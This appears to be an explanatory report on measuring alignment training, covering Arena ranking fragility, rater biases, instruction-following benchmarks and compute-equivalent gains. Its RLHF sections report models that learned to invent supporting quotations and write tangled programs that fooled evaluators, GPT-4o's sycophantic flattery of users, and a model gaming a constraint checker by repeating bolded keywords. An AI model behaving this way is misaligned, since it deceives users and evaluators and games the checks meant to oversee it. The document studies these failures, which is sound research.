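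Arena keeps changing its method. It can adjust ratings for length and formatting, and it weights votes to correct for showing some models more often than others. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began on 12 May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, and their votes include no ties. The new votes also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the visitor had been talking to, so Arena added corrections for both. A rise of a few points between two dates may therefore be partly due to a change in method.

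With models this close, a handful of votes can decide which comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched older Arena data for the most influential votes. Removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough to swap first and second place. In both of those votes, the second-placed model had lost to one ranked below fortieth. This is a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never have that effect. It is also more a sign of fragile ranks than of fragile ratings, since the two leaders were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. Basketball rankings were fragile too, and removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change first place. MT-bench, which used 80 carefully written questions, expert judges and only six models, was much sturdier, and changing its leader required removing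 92 of 3,355 votes.

Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's position. It calculates the best possible rank by counting the models whose whole confidence interval lies above that model's, then adding one. In the 2025 sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first among the ten models listed. OpenAI's o3 was fourth, but its interval overlapped with so many others that it could have been anywhere from second to ninth.

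### Testing many versions and publishing one

Confidence intervals do not account for a company testing several versions and publishing only the best. Suppose it submits ten identical copies of a model, and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each rating then has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the ten will, on average, be about 17 points too high by chance.

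Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that this kind of testing was common. Meta had 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from this noise.

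The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues give their simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation for identical copies gives about 14 points, so luck alone could plausibly produce LMArena's figure. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between versions, and the winner would then usually be the version voters like best.

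Fresh votes after release should remove the luck, as LMArena argues, but they can't show whether a model is generally better or just better suited to Arena's voters. For example, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its "experimental" Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which can help with training. In their experiment, training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the gain on Arena itself could be quite different.

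Both sides have a stake in this. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and Arena, according to its *FAQ*, earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, among others. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets any developer test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If the developer then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

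## Do raters reward instruction following or a pleasing style?

A rater may choose an answer because it does what the user asked, or because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with the user. A win rate counts all these choices alike. If alignment training mostly makes answers more appealing, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 overstates how much better it follows instructions, and a developer who relies on such figures will spend too much on alignment training.

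### Longer answers

Length is the easiest of these influences to measure. In OpenAI's summarisation work, it explained about a third of the gap between two kinds of training. AI judges also favour long answers. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, which also come from GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

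To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's choices. The log-odds that a model beats the baseline are

θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γ

Here θ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so another paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer than the other. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting ΔL to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers were equally long.

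After the correction for length, the detailed answers won 51.6% of comparisons and the concise ones 41.9%. The correlation between the ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's ranking also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models with RLHF dropped the most places, which suggests that their earlier success was partly due to longer answers.

But people like long answers as well, so the correction can remove something they want. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares the AI judge with people on three kinds of GPT-4 answer. The figures are win rates against AlpacaEval's reference answers:

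| Kind of answer | People | AI judge, uncorrected | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge's results were closer to people's in every row. The length-controlled figure estimates how the answers would compare at equal lengths, and even that estimate can be wrong. When the researchers used reference answers of similar length, people chose the answers written for quality 58.9% of the time. Length therefore accounted for a bit less than half of those answers' lead over 50%, but the formula had removed the whole lead. One possible cause is that the formula has to extrapolate when a model's answers are nearly all long or nearly all short. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for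 this.

### Confident answers

Rewarding confidence is more worrying than rewarding length, because a long answer may contain more of what the user wanted, but a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in models' answers and another group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less.

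The researchers then secretly instructed the models to sound either authoritative or cautious, and checked a subset of the answers themselves. They found factual errors in 24.6% of the authoritative answers and 12.5% of the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found them in 2.2% and 7.1%. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors and wrongly believed that the authoritative answers were more accurate. The researchers knew what they were testing, which could have biased their checks, but the bias would have to be very large to explain the 22-point gap between their error rate and the crowdworkers' for authoritative answers.

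The same study is more reassuring about instruction following in the narrow sense of meeting a request's formatting and length requirements. When crowdworkers marked whether an answer broke these requirements, their error rates stayed within five points of the researchers' own, and an authoritative tone made no significant difference. Such requirements are easier to check than facts because anyone can see whether a list has five items without doing a search.

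The evidence that InstructGPT kept to explicit limits more often than GPT-3 is stronger than the evidence that it made up information half as often. Both findings come from contractors' ratings, and people are fairly good at judging whether a response keeps to a limit but bad at spotting made-up information. OpenAI's contractors may have done better than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, because they had passed a screening test and InstructGPT tended to hedge.

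### Training on the judgement that later scores the model

RLHF makes raters' biases more important because it uses their judgement twice. Their choices train the reward model, and similar raters' choices decide the win rate. Suppose that a rater's score is the sum of how useful an answer is and how appealing its style is. Training will raise whichever of the two is easier to raise, and the final comparison will reward both. Pretraining, which uses no ratings, has no such advantage. Any comparison of the two stages by win rate therefore favours alignment training somewhat. (Small models that imitate a stronger model's answers can impress raters in a similar way.)

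It is harder to say how far this goes in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which choice was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 evaluators had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. The researchers compared answers from before and after RLHF.

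| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

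Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first setting, evaluators ended up judging answers less accurately than chance. The models had learned to invent supporting quotations and statistics, and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try.

A re-examination of the code makes these results look less general. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model for the question-answering task never received the story. The language model received only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, which left only persuasion to learn. When they supplied the full story and switched to a newer model that could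 read it, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with the Chatbot Arena reward. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original evaluators were misled, so the experiment is still good evidence that people approve wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade them, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Whether it does depends largely on whether raters and reward models can tell which answers are correct, and crowdworkers who miss nine factual errors in ten are poor judges of that.

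The critics accept that the problem has occurred in deployed systems, but attribute it to training on feedback from users, who differ from paid annotators. In the best-known case, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, but some of the company's expert testers had been closer to the truth in feeling that something was slightly off.

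### Instructions that a program can check

Researchers can remove the rater's taste from the measurement by using only instructions that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses short programs to check answers to 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint. A prompt may ask, for example, for an essay of at least 400 words without commas, or for an answer entirely in capital letters.

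IFEval's instruction-level score is the share of individual constraints that a model satisfies, and its prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model satisfies every constraint. A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time, independently, will satisfy three at once only 73% of the time. Either score can use strict or loose checking. If a prompt requires the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the strict check fails it because of the added asterisks. The loose check also tests versions of the answer with such marks, the first line and the last line removed, in every combination. It passes some good answers that the strict check fails, but it can also pass an answer that is one line too long. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the strict prompt level, and PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, scored 43.1%.

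By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained for IFEval's 25 constraints in particular. Their test, IFBench, combines 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, with 300 prompts based on real users' requests. Leading models that did well on IFEval, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

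Scores have risen much higher since then. In results that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published by June 2026, Grok 4.3 led IFBench with 83.3%. Ai2, which created the test, reports 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, but 54% to 59% for three Claude models. It also notes that this ranking differs from the one in Artificial Analysis's broader index of ability.

Another test gives nearly the opposite order. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, measures how well models acting as agents follow long company policies. Claude Opus 5.5 came first at 52.3%, ahead of Grok 4.7 at 44% and Gemini 4 Argon at 36.6%. These models are from a newer generation, so the comparison is not clean. But it would be odd to conclude from IFBench alone that Claude models are bad at following instructions, because counting words and following company policies seem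 to be fairly separate skills.

### Do the two measures agree?

The most useful evidence comes from training one model in different ways and scoring each version on both measures. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. In constraint training, a program rewards the model for each constraint it satisfies.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
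|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint training with a preference reward added | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Preference training raised all three scores, so a higher win rate did come with better instruction following. But the win rate almost tripled, while the IFBench score rose by less than five points. The win rate alone would have led readers to badly overestimate the improvement in following unfamiliar constraints.

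Constraint training then raised the IFBench score by 19 points and lowered the win rate by 12. In one example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords and highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the shop. Checking programs, like raters, miss some faults, and training exploits what they miss. Adding a preference reward recovered most of the lost win rate but erased most of the IFBench gain.

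The contrast is even starker for Qwen2.5 7B, a base model trained directly on constraints, without demonstrations or preferences. It scored 87.8% on IFEval and 53.7% on IFBench, the harder test, where it beat the Tülu model, but it won only 1.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. An AI model judged the responses in these experiments. People might have rated them higher, but probably not by much.

AI judges also assess instruction following unreliably. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they can tell which of several answers follows an instruction better, and their average accuracy was lower than on earlier tests of the same skill. Even a perfect judge's preference doesn't show that an answer follows the instruction, because the better of two answers may still break it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports abandoning an existing set of preference labels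 for this reason. Answer quality and instruction following also responded differently to the choice of training data in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026). Training on a smaller, better selection of examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave the best results on IFEval.

Learning from preferences can still improve instruction following. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used programs to decide which answer in each pair was the good one, then trained on 12,000 such pairs with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that already had alignment training improved from 71.2% to 90.7% on held-out IFEval prompts, and from 50.9% to 55.4% on FollowBench, which includes constraints that no program can check. It also gained 5.5 points on IFBench. The training pairs came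 from variations on other IFEval prompts, which helps to explain why the IFEval gain was so much larger.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code has made them much better at both. It is less clear that reasoning helps them follow instructions. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when prompted to reason first. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The decline is partly due to the added prompt, which gives the model one more thing to do.

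Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, which kept the parameters and the task the same. With reasoning on, five Qwen3 models lost between 0.6 and 3.5 points on IFEval. Of four Hunyuan models, from the Chinese company Tencent, three gained up to 3.3 points and one stayed level. Although these average changes were small, between 10% and 24% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

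Reasoning helped on constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as counting or coordinating its parts, and hurt on those that depend on exact form, where one stray comma counts as a failure. For the Qwen3 models, the planning group gained 5.3 points and the exact-form group lost 8.5. Much of that loss came from answers whose length had changed, and among pairs of similar length the loss was only about 2 points. Senthil Kumar chose the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but all four Hunyuan models then showed the same split.

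There is less evidence on training a model to reason than on turning reasoning on. When Pyatkin and colleagues gave base models constraint training with a reasoning format, the models scored higher on IFBench than versions that had alignment training first and answered directly (53.7% versus 45.9% for Qwen2.5). This training rewarded models for obeying constraints, so a developer can't assume that training that rewards only correct mathematics will also improve instruction following.

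### What no program can check

Tests scored by a program leave out most of what InstructGPT's customers asked for, which was mainly open-ended writing and ideas. Responses to such requests can only be judged by a person's preference or against a written list of criteria.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much such lists miss. Their data, published in October 2026, cover 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements in seven fields, from merged code and prize-winning papers to votes on jokes. They used several automated methods to find criteria that predict which texts people favour, then trained three kinds of model to predict the judgements. The first used only what programs can measure, the second added written criteria that an AI judge applied, and the third also read the text. If the third predicts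 better than the second, it has learned something about people's taste that the criteria do not express.

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. In mathematics, they missed 8% to 26%, depending on the task, because people also care whether a proof is clear or surprising. They tended to miss more where more people took part in the judgement.

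The gap remained after the researchers tried to account for two things that could explain it: bias, such as a liking for length, and criteria that nobody had found yet. They removed influences unrelated to quality, such as the time of day of a post, and estimated the value of undiscovered criteria from how often new ones were still turning up in the last round of searching. They do not claim that what remains is tacit knowledge, which people share but cannot put into words. The judgements are also about texts that people wrote for other people, so they may not carry over exactly to chatbot answers.

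When a preference model gave more weight to written criteria, it captured less of the preference that the criteria left unexpressed, but learning that unexpressed preference did not make it worse at following the criteria. A developer who replaced raters with checklists and programs to avoid their taste for length and confidence would therefore also lose some of their judgement of quality. The loss would be greater in creative writing, where the criteria missed more than in most fields, than in coding or mathematics.

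## How much pretraining compute is alignment training worth?

Win rates and instruction-following scores can show that alignment training helps, but a developer dividing a budget also needs to know how much extra pretraining would have brought the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures this as the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match a later improvement. It estimates the gain from InstructGPT's alignment training at more than 3,900, based on people's preferences. Taken literally, this means that alignment training, which used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, improved the model as much as scaling up that pretraining compute thousands of times.

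### Calculating the gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the improvement to a model trained with the same compute and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute with which a model without the improvement would reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Every model should be compute-optimal, meaning that no cheaper training run would have reached the same performance.

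Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so for most improvements they calculated a lower bound on the gain from published results. If a small model with the improvement beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the large model's training compute divided by the small model's. Brown and colleagues trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of compute between two of them is roughly the ratio of their parameters. For the models with 175 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, that ratio is about 135, which Davidson and colleagues round to 130. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20.

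For InstructGPT, they used OpenAI's chart of win rates against the 175B SFT model. On their reading, SFT improved on a prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and RLHF improved on SFT by more than a 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying the two gives 3,900, though a footnote to the same passage multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520, without explaining the 4. On three language benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a gain above 130, but on many others they found little or no gain. They call the estimate based on win rates "overly optimistic" because RLHF trains a model on what the win rate measures.

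### Why the number is so large

Adding a few-shot prompt to GPT-3 takes no training, yet on the same chart it helped more than making the model 130 times larger. If the factors can be multiplied, the prompt's factor should be included too. InstructGPT's gain over plain GPT-3 would then be 130 × 30 × 130, or about 500,000, which seems implausibly large.

The trouble is that the win rates of unaligned models hardly rise with size. Suppose a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. An improvement of Δ points then converts to a gain of

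10^(Δ/b)

If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds b points to a score, a 20-point improvement from alignment training is worth a factor of 100 in compute when b is 10, 10,000 when b is 5, and 10 billion when b is 2. A huge factor may therefore mean only that pretraining raises that score slowly.

Lower bounds partly hide this problem. The largest GPT-3 model had only 135 times the parameters of the smallest one that OpenAI aligned, so no single comparison could have produced a higher figure, and "more than 130" means only that the gain exceeded the range of sizes compared. Davidson and colleagues did fit a curve for Minerva, a Google model trained on scientific papers. They estimated that this training, combined with taking the most common of many sampled answers, produced a gain of 1.2 million on MATH. They took such figures as a sign that the curve was wrong.

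The three benchmarks with gains above 130 have the same weakness, which is that the unaligned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scores lower on them than a smaller unaligned model. One is TruthfulQA. In Ouyang and colleagues' results, a program judged 31.2% of the unaligned 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to be true, and 28.4% of the 175-billion-parameter model's. When the prompt told the models to answer only if certain, the large GPT-3 scored 57.0% and the small InstructGPT 35.5%, so the gain disappeared. The other two benchmarks are summarisation tests. The results table lists the same scores on both tests for all twelve models, which is almost certainly a copying error. Those scores measure overlap with a reference summary, and GPT-3 gets 0.197 with 6 billion parameters and 0.196 with 175 billion.

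On benchmarks where pretraining helps steadily, alignment training brings much smaller gains and sometimes lowers scores. The last column below comes from a straight line through the two GPT-3 scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute. With only two points per line, the results are rough.

| Benchmark, with worked examples | GPT-3, 6B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
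| HellaSwag (% correct) | 67.7 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 2.3 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 62.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 1.1 |
| DROP (F1) | 30.1 | 35.3 | 33.3 | 0.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 35.5 | 39.9 | 36.8 | 0.1 |

A gain of 0.1 means that, for translation, alignment training did as much damage as cutting pretraining compute by nine-tenths.

### Three more assumptions

Most of the GPT-3 models were far from compute-optimal, because their 300 billion training tokens suit a model with about 15 billion parameters. The largest was undertrained, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model was overtrained, at about 230 tokens per parameter. Undertraining the large model inflates the estimated gain, because a better-trained one would have performed as well with less compute, while overtraining the small model deflates it. It isn't clear which error is bigger, but such errors can matter a lot. Using Google's PaLM models, some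 of which were undertrained, Davidson and colleagues first estimated that prompting a model to reason step by step was worth more than a 9-fold increase in pretraining compute on many benchmarks. With models that were probably better trained, they estimated a 1.2-fold to 2-fold increase on seven datasets, although those tasks were also less mathematical.

The gain can also change with model size, and its value then depends on which of two reasonable definitions is used. One is the extra compute an unaligned model would need to match an aligned one. The other is the compute a developer could save by aligning a smaller model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as shifting the whole curve of ability against compute to the left by some factor, in which case the two definitions agree. They differ if larger models benefit more. Suppose that, with the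 same compute, an unaligned model scores 20 and an aligned one scores 50, and that each tenfold change in compute changes their scores by 10 and 20 points respectively. An unaligned model would need 1,000 times the compute to score 50, but an aligned model could score 20 with about one thirty-second of the compute, a 32-fold saving.

The gain of 3,900 multiplies a factor of 30, which compares SFT models with prompted GPT-3 models, by a factor of 130, which compares RLHF models with SFT models. The product is a gain in pretraining compute only if extra size helps models equally with and without SFT. The factor of 130 also requires the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to have at least matched the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which Ouyang and colleagues never state. Davidson and colleagues themselves suspect that improvements to the same task have diminishing returns when combined. A gain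 of 3,900 would also mean that an unaligned model needs about 29 times GPT-3's compute to match the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, and OpenAI had no such model to test.

Without the multiplication, the direct comparison supports a gain of more than 130-fold, as measured by human preference. People preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a prompt.

### Estimates with newer models

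More recent estimates for other techniques are much lower. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute, then used it to value the training that turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the gain was equivalent to about 9 times the pretraining compute. Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave multipliers from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. About half of this gain seemed to come from longer thinking when the model is used. Since gains multiply, that leaves roughly a threefold gain from the training itself. Creative writing showed almost no benefit. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) found in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* that letting a model look up its own pretraining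 data was worth about 5 times the compute on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

For instruction following, alignment training may not be equivalent to any single amount of pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models at each level of pretraining compute, using the 98th percentile of scores as the attainable limit. Base models were already close to that limit on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on IFEval and hard mathematics. Base models with more compute also often scored lower than ones with less. If the curve for base models goes up and down, or never reaches the post-trained score, step 3 of the calculation has several answers or none. Even when the curve gives an answer, Epoch AI warns that a very large gain may be "purely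 fictional", because there is not enough text for the pretraining run it implies.

### The cost of alignment training

The two published figures for InstructGPT's alignment training compute also differ, by a factor of almost six. OpenAI's numbers for the 175-billion-parameter model add up to 1.8% of pretraining compute, while Davidson and colleagues estimate 0.31% by counting tokens. They multiply 13,000 demonstrations by 16 passes and 2,048 tokens, the most the model can process at once, to get 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of GPT-3's 300 billion pretraining tokens. For reinforcement learning, they multiply 256,000 responses by 2,048 tokens, which gives 0.17%.

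The SFT figure agrees with OpenAI's. The reinforcement learning figure is about a tenth of OpenAI's 60 petaflop/s-days because it counts only the updates to the model on its own responses. The table below adds the other work, also assuming 2,048 tokens per example. The value function is a 6-billion-parameter network that PPO uses to predict a response's score.

| Work during RLHF of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days |
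|---|---|
| Updating the model on its responses | 6.4 |
| Generating the responses | 2.1 |
| Running the SFT model to calculate the drift penalty | 2.1 |
| Running the reward model and training the value function | 0.3 |
| Training on pretraining text, eight examples per response | 51 |
| Total | 62 |

The total is close to OpenAI's figure of 60. More than four-fifths of that compute went to protecting the model's existing abilities, a larger share than the doubling of training time would suggest. The shares differ because generating text token by token uses chips inefficiently, so generation takes up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

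### The whole bill

Pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter base model of the small InstructGPT took about 27 petaflop/s-days by the 6ND formula, in line with the 2.38 × 10²¹ FLOP listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The method used above puts the small InstructGPT's alignment training at about 1 petaflop/s-day. But its reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which took 139 petaflop/s-days to pretrain, five times as much as the base of the model people used.

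| Model | Its own pretraining | Alignment training | Pretraining behind the reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | 3,640 | 0 | 0 | 3,640 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3B | 27 | 1 | 139 | 167 |
| InstructGPT, 175B | 3,640 | 65 | 139 | 3,844 |

All figures are in petaflop/s-days and exclude human labour and trial runs. A developer starting from scratch could have built the small InstructGPT with about 1/22 of the compute used to train GPT-3. Excluding the reward model's pretraining, the fraction would be 1/130. OpenAI already had all the base models, so its own decision involved no additional pretraining compute.

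A smaller model saves the most compute when serving users. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the small model needs 2.6 billion operations and the large one 350 billion, a 135-fold difference. After about 250 million tokens, the small model has saved as much compute as its alignment training used. Even a developer who had only the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and had to pretrain both smaller models, would recover the compute used for training after about 42 billion tokens, a seventh of the number GPT-3 was trained on. Actual prices may differ by less than 135-fold, since they also depend on memory and on how fully the chips are used.

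Alignment training reduces the compute needed to serve a model of any size if it replaces a few-shot prompt, because the model has to process the prompt's worked examples with every request. In three cases that Davidson and colleagues examined, such prompts increased the compute per request by a factor of 5 to 50.

Not all of the 135-fold saving is due to alignment training, because a developer can also reduce the compute needed to serve a model through pretraining alone. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that counting this compute shifts the best choice towards smaller models trained on more tokens. A fair comparison for the small InstructGPT would be a base model designed to run on little compute, which GPT-3 was not.

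### Using the exchange rate

A developer who has already pretrained a large model hardly needs an exact figure for the gain. Alignment training added 1.8% to the compute for the 175-billion-parameter model, so on compute alone it was worth doing wherever the gain was above 1.018. That would hold for customers' writing requests even if the estimated gain of 3,900 were a thousand times too high. For translation, where the gain was about 0.1, alignment training isn't worth doing however little compute it takes.

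The figure is much less useful for deciding whether to do more alignment training, because it only compares OpenAI's original recipe with no alignment training.

It also doesn't show that alignment training can replace several generations of larger models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which discusses how regulators should use compute limits, cites Davidson and colleagues for nearly the opposite view, that improvements after pretraining are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" to the abilities of models with orders of magnitude more compute. The two claims are compatible because the 3,900 figure is about which answers people prefer, while regulators are concerned with what a model can do.

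## How much instruction following does a pretrained model already have?

Alignment training greatly changed how people judged GPT-3's answers while adding less than 2% to its compute. One explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model most of what it needed to follow instructions, and alignment training only got the model to use it. If so, very little alignment training should be enough.

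### One thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write a helpful answer, along with many other kinds of text, and only has to learn that users want the helpful answer.

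"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200. The prompts were varied, but the answers had a similar helpful tone. By the 6ND formula (6 × parameters × training tokens), all 15 passes over this data would take about 0.05 petaflop/s-days, roughly a hundredth of what supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT took.

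Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or found the two about equal in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples. This is the cleanest comparison because the two models shared their pretraining. LIMA's win over DaVinci003 doesn't show that RLHF adds nothing, because DaVinci003 started from a different base model. Testing that would require applying RLHF to LLaMA.

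In "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment," training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of its answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. A few examples of a new kind helped much more. The LIMA model had seen no conversations in its fine-tuning data, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. Retraining with 30 added dialogues reduced this to 1 of 46. The model probably already had some ability to hold a conversation from pretraining, because 30 dialogues seem too few to teach it from scratch.

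Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such examples take a lot of effort to write, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. The test may also have suited LIMA, because members of the team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts after much contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts.

### Three examples in a prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how alignment training changes a model's choice of each token. They had Llama 2 Chat, an aligned model from Meta, answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave its base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how the base model ranked the token that Llama 2 Chat chose next. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the two models differed most mostly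 concerned style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and tended to come early in the answer.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model always continued from text the aligned model had written, so its predictions never built on its own earlier choices. A difference at 22% of positions also means about 22 different choices in a 100-token answer. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which of the others to change could be very complicated.

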